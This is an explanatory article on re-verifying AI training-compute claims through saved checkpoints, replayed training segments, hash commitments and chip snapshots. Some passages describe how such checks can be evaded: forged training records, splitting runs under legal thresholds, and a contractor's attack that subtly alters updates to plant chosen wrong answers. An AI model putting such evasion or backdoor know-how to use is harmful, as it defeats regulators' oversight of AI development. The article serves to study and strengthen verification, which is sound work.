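# Keeping weight checkpoints and training data so that AI compute claims can be re-verified

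## What a compute claim says and what a training run leaves behind to check

A compute claim is a developer's statement of how much computation went into training an AI model. It usually includes the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the number of training steps. Anyone who has the finished model's weights can count its parameters, but the weights don't record how much data the developer used or how many steps the training took. Since 2021, researchers have therefore worked on methods in which the developer saves copies of the model from various points in the run, along with some or all of the training data. A verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor or another government, later re-runs a few segments of the training and checks whether the results agree with the saved copies.

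### Steps, tokens and the factor of six

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with a text to predict what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training usually starts from random weights and proceeds in steps. At each step the software takes a batch of training text, measures how badly the model predicts it (the loss), works out for every weight which direction would lower the loss (the gradient), and moves every weight slightly that way. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the simplest form of the update as

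*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − η · *g*ᵢ₋₁

where *W*ᵢ stands for all the weights after step *i*, *g*ᵢ₋₁ for the gradient of the average loss on that step's batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. If all batches have the same size, the number of steps is the total number of tokens divided by the tokens per batch.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The standard estimate is

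C ≈ 6ND

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six goes back to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running one token forward through the model takes about 2N operations, because each parameter enters into roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as much again.

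6ND is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers) out of N, while the later Chinchilla study counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. The difference is small at large scale, but context length can matter much more. The forward pass has a second term, 2 × layers × context length × model width, for comparing each token with the ones before it. With the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 405B (126 layers, a width of 16,384), that term adds about 4 percent at a context of 8,192 tokens and about two thirds at 131,072. A developer that trained mostly on very long texts could quote 6ND in good faith and still greatly understate its compute.

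Mixture-of-experts models need a different N. In these models a routing component sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, so most parameters are not used for any given token. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training, replaces the total parameter count with the number active per token. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) gives six times the active count as the usual rule for computation per token. A model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, takes about a tenth of the computation per token of a dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter on every token. A verifier therefore has to know the architecture as well as the number of weights in the file.

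A second way to estimate training compute is from the hardware. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, accepts an estimate that multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they achieved. The two methods use different records, so a large gap between their results is a reason to ask questions.

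### Thresholds in law, and reasons to misreport

Several laws now impose duties based on a model's total training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

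American states have set a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's presumption. California's law, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Illinois adopted the same figure on July 6, 2026, becoming the third state to act, after California and New York. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois went further than the other two by requiring an annual independent third-party audit. American Legal Blogger describes New York's scope as similar and says the Illinois audit requirement begins at the start of 2028. The Illinois law and New York's amended act both take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's heavier duties apply only to developers with more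 than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

For the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission counts more than the 6ND of a single run. It also counts fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission does not count evaluations or failed experiments. It allows an error of 30 percent of the reported estimate, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold. Re-running parts of the main training run can help check only part of the total, though usually the largest part.

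The obvious reason to understate compute is to stay below a threshold. A developer could report fewer tokens than it used, or leave out a phase of training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, describes another method. The developer reports one long run as many short ones, each below the threshold, and claims that each was initialized with the final weights of the one before.

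Some people also have reasons to overstate the compute they used. Jia and colleagues describe two. Someone who has stolen a model may claim to have trained it, and a contractor hired to train part of a model may return results without doing the computation. If inspectors tried to account for every chip a developer owns, the developer would have another reason to overstate, because nobody would look elsewhere for chip-hours already attributed to a declared run. A verifier therefore has to be able to catch both overstatement and understatement, and a method that catches one may well miss the other.

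### An example run

The arithmetic from here on uses one invented training run.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion, dense | assumed |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | assumed |
| Tokens per batch | 16 million | assumed |
| Steps | 937,500 | 15 trillion ÷ 16 million |
| Training compute | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion |
| Chips | 16,000, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second | assumed |
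| Utilization | 40% | assumed |
| Duration | about 65 days, or 6 seconds per step | compute ÷ (chips × peak × utilization) |

The example run is invented, but its size is realistic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports that the 405-billion-parameter model had a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and was trained on up to about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with utilization of 38 to 43 percent and batches of up to 16 million tokens. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) puts the model's training data at 15 trillion tokens. The Commission's guidelines put the H100's peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second, which the example rounds up.

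The example run uses 3.6 times the compute that triggers the European presumption and a little over a third of the American thresholds. To report a total below the European threshold, its developer would have to hide most of the computation. Reporting half the actual parameters and half the actual tokens would be enough, because it would lower the claimed total to 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The example is simpler than a real run because it keeps the batch size fixed. Meta's team began with batches of 4 million tokens, doubled them early on, and doubled them again after 2.87 trillion tokens. Applied to 15 trillion tokens, that schedule gives about 1.12 million steps instead of 937,500 for the same 6ND, so a step count is of little use without the batch sizes.

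### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the model's weights at one step. Developers already save checkpoints so that a run can recover from failures. In one 54-day period of the Llama 3 405B run, Meta's team counted 466 interruptions, or about one every three hours, and 419 of them were unplanned. Because the chips work in lockstep, one failed chip can force the entire job to restart from the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. In the example run, a failure 500 steps after the last checkpoint loses 50 minutes of work on 16,000 chips, so developers have good reason to save often. Recovery needs only a recent copy, though, so they can delete the older ones. Under the retention proposals, developers would mostly just have to keep those older copies, but this requires a lot of storage because each copy can take terabytes.

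Resuming a run properly requires the optimizer state as well as the weights. Large models are trained with optimizers such as AdamW, which Meta used for Llama 3. For every weight, these optimizers keep a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, together called the optimizer state, and use them to set the direction and size of each update. Suppose a weight's gradients have recently averaged +0.1 and the next batch gives −0.2. With a common setting, under which the old average counts for nine tenths, the new average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = +0.07, so the optimizer lowers the weight. A verifier who loads the same weight but starts with empty averages uses only the −0.2, and so raises it. The two computations therefore differ from the first step, even though both parties are honest and the data are identical.

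Shavit therefore notes that a checkpoint should include the optimizer state whenever the run uses an optimizer of this kind. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), which describes a recent scheme for checking scientific training runs, gives a fuller list: the weights, the optimizer state, the order of the batches, and the state of any random alterations that the software makes to the training examples. The checkpoint should also include the step number, since the learning rate changes over the run. For Llama 3 405B, the learning rate rose over the first 8,000 steps and was then scheduled to decline over 1.2 million. For checking purposes, a checkpoint is full if rerunning the next step from it gives the same result. Shavit calls the complete record a training transcript: the settings and random seed, the training data in order, and the checkpoints.

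Meta's team changed the data mix several times during training, so a verifier needs the batches the model actually saw and cannot work them out from the original plan. The final pre-trained model was also an average of several late checkpoints. Even a perfect replay of the last stretch of such a run will not reproduce the published weights unless the developer has also kept the checkpoints that went into the average.

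### Why not re-run everything

Shavit gives four reasons why the most direct check, training the model again and comparing the results, is unworkable. The developer would have to hand over its data, settings and weights. The check would take as much computation as the original, which for the example run means another 65 days on 16,000 chips. Tiny hardware-level differences in arithmetic would make the two runs diverge, so an honest developer could fail the check. And a dishonest developer might construct a false transcript that leads to the right weights, so even an exact match would not prove how the model was originally trained.

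Rerunning a whole training run would be too expensive to do routinely, but drift is the bigger problem. Nguyen and colleagues add that two runs from different random starting points end with different, equally valid weights, so without the original starting point there is no single correct result to compare against. But a few steps rerun from a known full checkpoint, with a known sequence of batches, give the same result except for small rounding differences.

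A verifier can exploit this by checking segments, the stretches between consecutive checkpoints. If the developer of the example run saves a full checkpoint every 1,000 steps, replaying one segment takes 100 minutes on the original hardware, about a thousandth of the run. The number of segments to replay and the way to choose them depend on what kind of cheating the verifier expects.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

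If a developer hands over its training records after learning which segments the verifier will check, it can concentrate on making those segments look right. To prevent this, the developer needs to commit to the whole record before learning the selection, preferably without showing the record to anyone.

A developer can commit to a checkpoint without revealing the weights by publishing the checkpoint's cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file yields a completely different string, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same hash. If the developer later produces a different file, anyone can see that its hash does not match the published one.

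A developer can commit to all its checkpoints by publishing one hash, called a Merkle root, instead of a separate hash for each. Suppose there are four checkpoints, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each one, hashes the first two hashes together, does the same with the last two, and hashes those two results into the root, which it publishes. When the verifier asks for C, the developer hands over C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, then combines that with the hash for A and B. If the final hash matches the published root, the verifier knows that C belonged to the original set, without seeing the other three checkpoints.

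The number of extra hashes grows by one each time the set doubles. The example run, saved every 1,000 steps, has just under 1,000 checkpoints, so ten hashes, or 320 bytes, are enough to show that any one of them is in the record. Nguyen and colleagues use this construction for checkpoints. In Shavit's scheme, the developer first reports hashes of its transcripts and reveals the contents only later, inside a computing cluster that both sides trust.

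A commitment shows that a record has not changed since a certain date, but not that the record was true on that date, because a developer can hash a made-up checkpoint as easily as a genuine one. Early commitments are therefore more useful than late ones. Shavit suggests that developers commit to the settings and the training batches before the run begins, when they cannot yet know what weights it will produce. He concedes that this is hard to extend to reinforcement learning, where the data is generated during training.

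The developer has to give the verifier the saved weights, because comparing a hash of the replayed weights with the commitment is not enough. Even when the developer is honest, hardware can cause a replay to differ from the original run in the last decimal place of one weight, which changes the hash entirely. The verifier instead hashes the saved weights to confirm that they are the ones the developer committed to, then measures how far the replayed weights are from them.

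## Proof-of-Learning: re-running the steps between saved checkpoints

The idea of checking a training run one segment at a time goes back to Proof-of-Learning, a scheme Jia and colleagues published in 2021. It was designed mainly to settle who owns a model, not for regulation. The real developer can produce some of the thousands of intermediate states from training as evidence, while a thief has only the finished weights.

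Proof-of-Learning requires that checking a training record take no more work than the training did, and that forging one take at least as much. If forging does take that much work, a thief who wants a record might as well train a model honestly.

### What the developer logs

At every step, the developer records which training examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It also saves the weights every *k* steps, so *k* is the checkpoint interval and the length of a segment. Keeping this record doesn't change the training itself. When training ends, the developer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it with a timestamp, which stops anyone else from copying it and claiming to have had it first.

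The training data can stay with the developer until the verifier asks for particular batches. The published hashes stop the developer from making up a dataset afterwards that fits the saved weights. Jia and colleagues also calculate how much of the data the verifier sees. If it replays a fraction *p* of the steps in each of *E* passes over the data, the expected share is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*E*. Their own experiments used 200 passes, so replaying 1 percent of the steps would expose about 87 percent of the data. For a language model that goes through its data once, the expected share is just *p*, so a developer worried about confidentiality reveals much less.

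The record must also show where training started. If the developer began from random weights, the verifier tests statistically whether each layer's first recorded weights look like draws from the claimed random distribution. In the experiments, a small network failed this test after seven training steps on average, and a larger network failed after one. If the developer began from an existing model, it needs a record for that model too, and so on back to a random start. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and present the stolen weights as a lucky starting point. The same rule helps against a developer that reports one long run as many short ones.

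### How the verifier picks segments and replays them

After checking the signature and the starting weights, the verifier proceeds as follows.

1. It measures how far the weights moved between each pair of consecutive checkpoints.
2. Within each pass over the data, it sorts the segments by that distance and picks the *Q* largest.
3. For each segment it picked, it gets the training examples from the developer and checks them against the published hashes.
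4. It loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment and runs the *k* steps with the recorded batches and settings.
5. It measures the distance between the weights it arrives at and the weights in the record. If the distance exceeds the tolerance, δ, it rejects the record.

The verifier starts with the largest changes because honest training moves the weights in small steps. A thief might join a short genuine run from random weights to a few genuine steps that start from the stolen model, and hope that nobody replays the step that joins them. With 78,000 steps in the record, a verifier that replayed 200 at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of checking that step. But the weights change there by about as much as the distance between two unrelated models, so a verifier that checks the largest changes first finds it at once.

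Jia and colleagues concede that a cheater who knows how few segments the verifier will check can plan around the largest-first rule, and they suggest also replaying some randomly chosen segments. SciCheck, the 2026 scheme, chooses segments at random. The largest-first rule also suits language models poorly. Their developers often go through the data about once, so the verifier would pick the largest changes from the entire run. If the learning rate peaks early and then declines, as in Llama 3, those changes would probably cluster near the start, leaving most of the run unchecked.

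### The first experiments

Jia and colleagues tried the scheme on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained on 50,000 small images for 200 passes, or 78,000 steps. They wanted to know how close an honest replay comes to the original. A raw distance between two sets of weights means little by itself, so they divided it by a reference distance:

normalized error = max over *t* of *d*(*W*ₜ₊ₖ, *W*′ₜ₊ₖ) / *d*_ref

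*W*ₜ₊ₖ stands for the recorded weights at the end of a segment that starts at step *t*, *W*′ₜ₊ₖ for the replayed weights, and *d* for a distance measure, such as Euclidean distance. The reference distance *d*_ref is the average distance between two models with the same architecture and training data but different random initial weights and data order. A normalized error of 0 means a perfect replay, while 1 means the replay is as far from the original as a separately trained model would be on average.

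For ResNet-20, measured with the Euclidean distance, the results were:

| What the verifier replays at a stretch | Normalized error |
|---|---|
| One step | 0.001 |
| All 78,000 steps | 0.955 |
| All 78,000 steps, with the training library's deterministic setting | 0.569 |

An honest replay of the whole run, from the same starting weights and with the same batches, ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. The deterministic setting, which makes the library avoid algorithms whose results vary from run to run, cut the error by less than half, and it brought no similar reduction for ResNet-50. It also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

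Re-running shorter segments worked much better. With one checkpoint per pass through the training data (every 390 steps), the ResNet-20 error was lower than when the whole run was repeated with the deterministic setting. Developers commonly save that often already, so Jia and colleagues count no extra storage for these checkpoints. Saving the weights at 16 bits per number instead of 32 halves the space and adds little error.

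Saving fewer checkpoints reduces storage but can force the verifier to replay more of the run. With one checkpoint per pass, each pass is a single segment, so a verifier that checks even one segment per pass replays the entire run. If the developer saves ten times per pass, the same verifier replays a tenth of the run, but the developer has to keep 2,000 copies of the weights instead of 200. A language model trained in one pass avoids this problem, since the verifier can pick a handful of segments from the whole run.

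### Why two honest replays differ

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding a second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

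On real chips, the differences start in much less significant digits, but rounding can carry them into more significant ones. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813… and 0.2 with 32-bit numbers and then rounding to 16 bits. The sum, about 23.38281, is almost exactly halfway between the neighboring 16-bit numbers 23.375 and 23.390625, so the order of addition can change which one it rounds to.

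A graphics processor (GPU), the chip used for most AI training, splits each large matrix multiplication among thousands of threads. Chips with different numbers of compute units split the work differently, and so do different kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation. Memory fetch times also vary, which can change the order in which partial results arrive. When Srivastava and colleagues fixed the software version, random seed and deterministic settings, repeated runs on one type of GPU produced identical results, but runs on different types still produced different models. Verification is therefore much easier when the verifier has the same chips as the developer.

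The differences grow because each step builds on the last. A rounding difference in the first step slightly changes the weights, which changes the gradient in the second step, and the hardware then adds a new rounding difference. Jia and colleagues model these rounding differences as a small independent random term in every update. Under that assumption, the uncertainty about where the training ends up (its entropy) grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the number of paths the run could have taken grows exponentially. Replaying in segments limits this growth because every replay starts again from recorded weights.

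### Where to set the tolerance

The tolerance has to be larger than the error of any honest replay and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Jia and colleagues suggest starting with the average size of a few gradient updates. They say that the verifier must calibrate the tolerance in advance for the hardware, model, data and checkpoint interval, or that a law could prescribe it instead.

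A tolerance that is too tight produces false alarms, which add up over many segments. If an honest segment passes 99.5 percent of the time, an honest developer has a 95 percent chance of passing 10 checks but only a 61 percent chance of passing 100. If the tolerance is too loose, false segments pass. Longer segments make the tolerance harder to choose, because honest error grows with length and the verifier has to loosen the tolerance to match. Most later work is aimed at removing the noise or measuring it better.

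### Recording how each number was rounded

Srivastava and colleagues eliminated the differences in results between chips, at least on a small scale. In their scheme, the developer and the verifier both compute with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after every layer of the model. Differences between chips first appear in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one chip may round up and the other down, and the two runs then drift apart. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in these close cases, and the verifier follows the log.

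This method produced identical weights for every pairing of three Nvidia GPU types, both in full training of ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and in fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The verifier had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. In this scheme the verifier repeats the whole training run, but it could also use the same log to replay single segments.

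The weak point is the size of the log, which for GPT-2 was about 20 megabytes per step after compression. Srivastava and colleagues compare this with 2.78 gigabytes for storing the weights, about 140 times as much, but their comparison assumes that a Proof-of-Learning developer saves the weights at every step, which the 2021 experiments had already shown to be unnecessary. For ResNet-50, the log took more than 90 megabytes per step, about as much as the model's weights.

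The log also grows with the number of tokens in a batch, and large runs use far bigger batches than these tests did. With the dimensions of Llama 3 405B, logging just one value per token for each unit of the model's width in each layer, forward and backward, takes about 13 terabytes for a step of 16 million tokens. That is several times the size of the weights, and the developer would have to write a log that large at each of the example run's 937,500 steps, because the developer can't know which steps the verifier will pick. The method shows that exact replay across different chips is possible, but it doesn't look usable for a run of that size.

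### Fixing the order, and narrowing a dispute to one operation

Fixing the order of additions removes the need to log the effects of a varying order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a library called RepOps. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, and RepOps always adds those products in the same order, so two different GPUs produce exactly the same bits. The chip can still compute the entries in parallel and in any order, because they don't depend on one another.

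With RepOps, multiplying large matrices took about 30 to 60 percent longer. Training a Llama model with one billion parameters took 67 percent longer on an Nvidia A100 and 374 percent longer on the older and smaller T4. RepOps also works only with 32-bit numbers and on one GPU at a time, while large runs use lower precision and spread each step over thousands of chips. Arun and colleagues leave support for many chips to future work.

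Exact agreement lets a verifier settle disputes with very little computation, which is the paper's main subject. Suppose a client gives the same training job to two firms and gets back different weights. At least one firm is wrong, and the verifier, which may have hardly any computing power, has to find out which.

The verifier first looks for the step where the two runs diverged. Each firm sends hashes of, say, 100 checkpoints spread evenly over the run, and the verifier finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. In the example run, this narrows the search to 9,375 steps. The firms re-run those steps, which takes about 16 hours on the original 16,000 chips, and send hashes of 100 checkpoints from that stretch. That leaves 94 steps, and a third round narrows the search to a single step. Altogether, each firm repeats about 1 percent of its training. With 20 checkpoints per round,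 it would repeat 5 to 6 percent but need less storage.

Each firm then lists hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, in a fixed order. The verifier finds the first entry where the lists differ. If the firms agree on the input but disagree on the output, the verifier runs that operation itself, which takes roughly a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. The result is guaranteed to be right as long as one of the two firms is honest.

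A regulator that deals with a single developer has no second full run to compare with, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply. But the narrowing procedure could still help when the regulator replays a segment. If the regulator's result differs from the record and the developer blames the regulator's equipment, a third party could settle the dispute by repeating one operation instead of the whole segment. Cryptographic proofs of training would remove the need for any replay, but Arun and colleagues estimate that they require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

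### Measuring the noise: OVIG

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, accept that different chips give different results and focus on telling this noise apart from cheating. They consider the case of a company that pays a contractor to adapt an open model to the company's own data.

The verifier replays a segment as in Proof-of-Learning, but compares gradients instead of weights. It computes the gradient on the same batch at the segment's recorded end point and at the end point of its own replay. It then sorts the differences between the two gradients by size and compares 23 points of that distribution, from the smallest differences to the largest, with a boundary fixed in advance. The boundary is three times the largest differences found in honest replays on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, to leave a safety margin. The verifier uses the whole distribution because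 a single overall distance can hide a change concentrated in a few weights.

Honest replays rarely failed. Even without the threefold margin, a boundary calibrated on the first 100 steps rejected at most 0.43 percent of the next 3,000, across seven combinations of model, data and layers. The worst rate, 1.1 percent of honest segments with the margin included, came from using a boundary calibrated on one dataset to check training on another. At that rate, a verifier that checked 25 segments would reject about a quarter of honest developers, if the errors are independent.

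Su and colleagues then tested several ways of cheating. In the one most relevant to compute claims, a contractor declares ten small batches per step but processes only nine. OVIG caught every instance, and the differences were on average more than a thousand times the boundary. This is encouraging for detecting overstated compute claims, since the contractor skipped only a tenth of the work.

A loose tolerance can miss a much subtler attack, in which the contractor does all the work but slightly alters the updates so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer to certain inputs. Su and colleagues tried this attack against the older weight-distance test. They set the test's tolerance to the largest distance seen in honest replays and had the contractor alter the updates as much as that tolerance allowed. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded without detection.

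| Model | 1 step per segment | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (language) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (language) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With OVIG's gradient test, the figure was zero for all three models at every length. OVIG's developers ran this comparison and also built the version of the older test used in it, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, the pattern fits the 2021 paper's findings about noise, since longer segments need a wider tolerance, which leaves more room for cheating.

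The table is less alarming for compute claims than it looks, because the contractor in this attack uses as much computation as it declares, or slightly more. Detecting hidden manipulation requires a very tight test, but a verifier that only wants to know whether the declared batches went through the model can use a looser one.

Based on the same measurements, Su and colleagues recommend the longest interval at which both the false-alarm rate and the strongest undetected push stay below preset limits, because longer intervals leave fewer checkpoints to store. They estimated the storage and computation needed for a million-step run that trains 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters. Saving every step would take 90.6 tebibytes, while saving every 2,000 steps would take 46.5 gibibytes. With a committee of five verifiers and 5 percent of the segments (25) opened, verification added 14.3 percent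 to the total computation.

These figures are for the simplest kind of optimizer, which keeps no running averages. With AdamW, each saved copy would be about three times as large, and OVIG is not designed to detect attacks on the optimizer state. The largest model tested so far, a Llama model in the RepOps experiments, has 8 billion parameters, one fiftieth as many as the example run. A verifier would have to measure the noise again at the scale of the example run before it could confidently set a tolerance.

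### Do large training systems reproduce their results exactly?

Some developers now report that they can repeat training exactly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes kernels that give bit-for-bit identical results throughout training and use, with minimal loss of speed. The report traces most of the variation in training to additions that the chip carries out in whatever order the partial results arrive, so the new kernels keep that order constant. They also ensure that a token produces the same bits wherever it is in a batch. DeepSeek wanted exact repetition because it makes faults in hardware and software easier to find and keeps the later stages of training consistent with the earlier ones, not because it helps with verification.

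Reinforcement learning has given other groups a similar reason to make computation deterministic. The model generates text with one program and learns from it with another, and small numerical differences between the two disrupt the learning. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses a major source of variation at large scale. When several chips share one matrix multiplication, changing the number of chips changes the order of the additions. The paper's kernels always add in the same tree-shaped order, however many chips take part, so the two programs' results match bit for bit.

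*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early set of such kernels for running models reduced throughput by about 61.5 percent, and that a later version brought the overhead down to about 34 percent and extended the approach to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. The paper calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem, which seems fair given DeepSeek's report. But a verifier can't assume that a training run is exactly reproducible. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) trains small language models with fixed random seeds, and repeated runs of the same configuration still differ in loss by up to about 0.02 nats because of the order of additions on the GPU.

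If a developer trains deterministically, checking becomes much simpler because the tolerance drops to zero and the verifier can compare hashes instead of measuring distances. Segments can be as long as the verifier is willing to replay, so the developer can keep fewer checkpoints. The verifier needs the same kernels and most likely the same type of chip, which may mean replaying on the developer's own machines or on an identical cluster. A regulator that wanted replay to work could reasonably ask developers to train this way, since at least one already does so for its own convenience.

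### What a passed test is worth to a regulator

Replaying some segments exactly does not verify the others, so the method's security depends heavily on how hard it is to forge a record. Jia and colleagues tried several kinds of forgery and found none that succeeded with little compute, but they could not prove that none exists, and they stated a central part of their security argument as a conjecture. Other researchers later produced false records that passed the original test using less compute than honest training, in papers that Srivastava and colleagues and Arun and colleagues both cite.

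A regulator therefore shouldn't accept a passed Proof-of-Learning test as proof that the developer used the computation it claims. A failed test is more informative if the tolerance is well calibrated, because an honest developer with complete records should pass. Replay is still useful as part of a stronger procedure that includes random selection, early commitments and better noise control.

Another problem is that Proof-of-Learning was designed to stop people who claim more work than they did, whereas a developer hiding a run above a legal threshold claims less. Proof-of-Learning tries to make forgery take as much computation as training, but a developer that has already paid for a large run may be willing to pay for a smaller one too, or for a convincing record of one. The developer also knows the random seeds and the order of the batches, which the thief in the 2021 paper did not. Shavit's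 2023 proposal is designed for this harder case.

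## Shavit's 2023 proposal: chip snapshots and stored training transcripts

In Proof-of-Learning, the verifier sees only what the developer chooses to record. A developer can hide a run by leaving it out, and replaying the recorded runs won't reveal it. Shavit's proposal therefore also collects evidence from the chips. Every data-center AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights it holds in memory, and the developer would later have to account for each copy with a training transcript that leads to those weights.

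Shavit intends the proposal for governments that oversee companies and for states that check each other's compliance with a treaty. The precedent is nuclear inspection, where inspectors have to find out how a country runs its centrifuges because the same kinds can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. AI chips pose a similar problem, because training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a harmless one. Shavit assumes that the developer may want to break the rules, but only if it can still appear to comply. Refusing to cooperate would count against it, as in a financial audit.

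### One audit, from the chip to the verdict

A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so developers divide the weights among many chips, each of which updates its share at every step. If the example run's 16,000 chips divided its 400 billion weights evenly and kept no duplicates, each would hold 25 million. That is enough to identify the run. Even with each weight rounded to a single bit, there are 2^25,000,000 possible combinations, so a different run will practically never produce the same one by chance.

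The audit begins when the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, briefly freezes the chip, copies its share of the weights to the host computer and hashes the copy. This copy is a chip snapshot. The firmware takes snapshots at random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's calculations, because a developer who could predict them could load fake weights just before each one. The developer stores the snapshot. The firmware either keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If the firmware sends the hash, the chip stays frozen until the server confirms receipt.

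Suppose the firmware takes a snapshot of one chip at step 612,340 of the example run. The developer keeps the training transcript, including a full checkpoint every 1,000 steps. At regular intervals, the developer sends the verifier the snapshot hashes from its chips and hashes of the corresponding transcripts.

The verifier then picks chips at random for inspection. It needs to know which chips the developer owns, so the proposal includes an international register that tracks every chip from the factory to its current owner. An inspector visits the data center, or the developer removes the storage drives from the selected chips and ships the chips to a neutral site. The inspector checks the serial number to confirm that the developer still owns the chip, reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit wants physical inspections because someone with unlimited access to a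 chip can defeat its electronic protections, but most ways of doing so leave damage that is very hard to hide.

Next, the verifier decides which parts of the transcripts to replay. To help the verifier choose, the developer may have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints. The developer could prove cryptographically that these distances are correct without revealing the weights.

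The replay takes place in a cluster of chips that both sides trust. The cluster has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage, so the developer's data can't leak out. A neutral third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together. The verifier provides the hashes, and the developer provides the data, settings and checkpoints. The cluster confirms that these match the hashes, loads the checkpoint from step 612,000, runs 340 steps and compares the relevant share of the resulting weights with the snapshot. If the difference is within the tolerance, the transcript passes. The verifier learns only whether it passed, and a failure leads to an investigation.

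Those 340 steps took 34 minutes on the original 16,000 chips. A trusted cluster with 160 chips of the same kind would need more than two days, even at the same efficiency. Its results would probably also differ more from the original run's, so the verifier would need a wider tolerance.

Once the transcript has passed verification, the verifier can check the compute claim by having the cluster count the parameters, tokens and steps. It can also have the cluster examine a sample of the data or test the finished model. The snapshots make it harder for a developer to understate a run. If the developer claims to have stopped halfway, its transcript ends at step 468,750, so a snapshot of weights from step 612,340 won't match it.

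### How many chips inspectors have to check

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because one incriminating snapshot is enough. Shavit calculates how many chips they must examine from the quantities below. The values are for a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100s.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | to be calculated |
| *p* | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
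| *H* | Compute threshold, in FLOP | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| *a* | FLOP that one chip can perform per day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| *C* | Chips the developer owns | 100,000 |
| *T* | Length of the run, in days | 365 |
| *T*ₘ | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |
| *f* | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

The formula is easier to read in two parts:

*q* = *H* / (*a* · *T* · *C*) × (1 − e^(−*f* · *T*ₘ))

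*s* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*) × *T*ₘ / *T*

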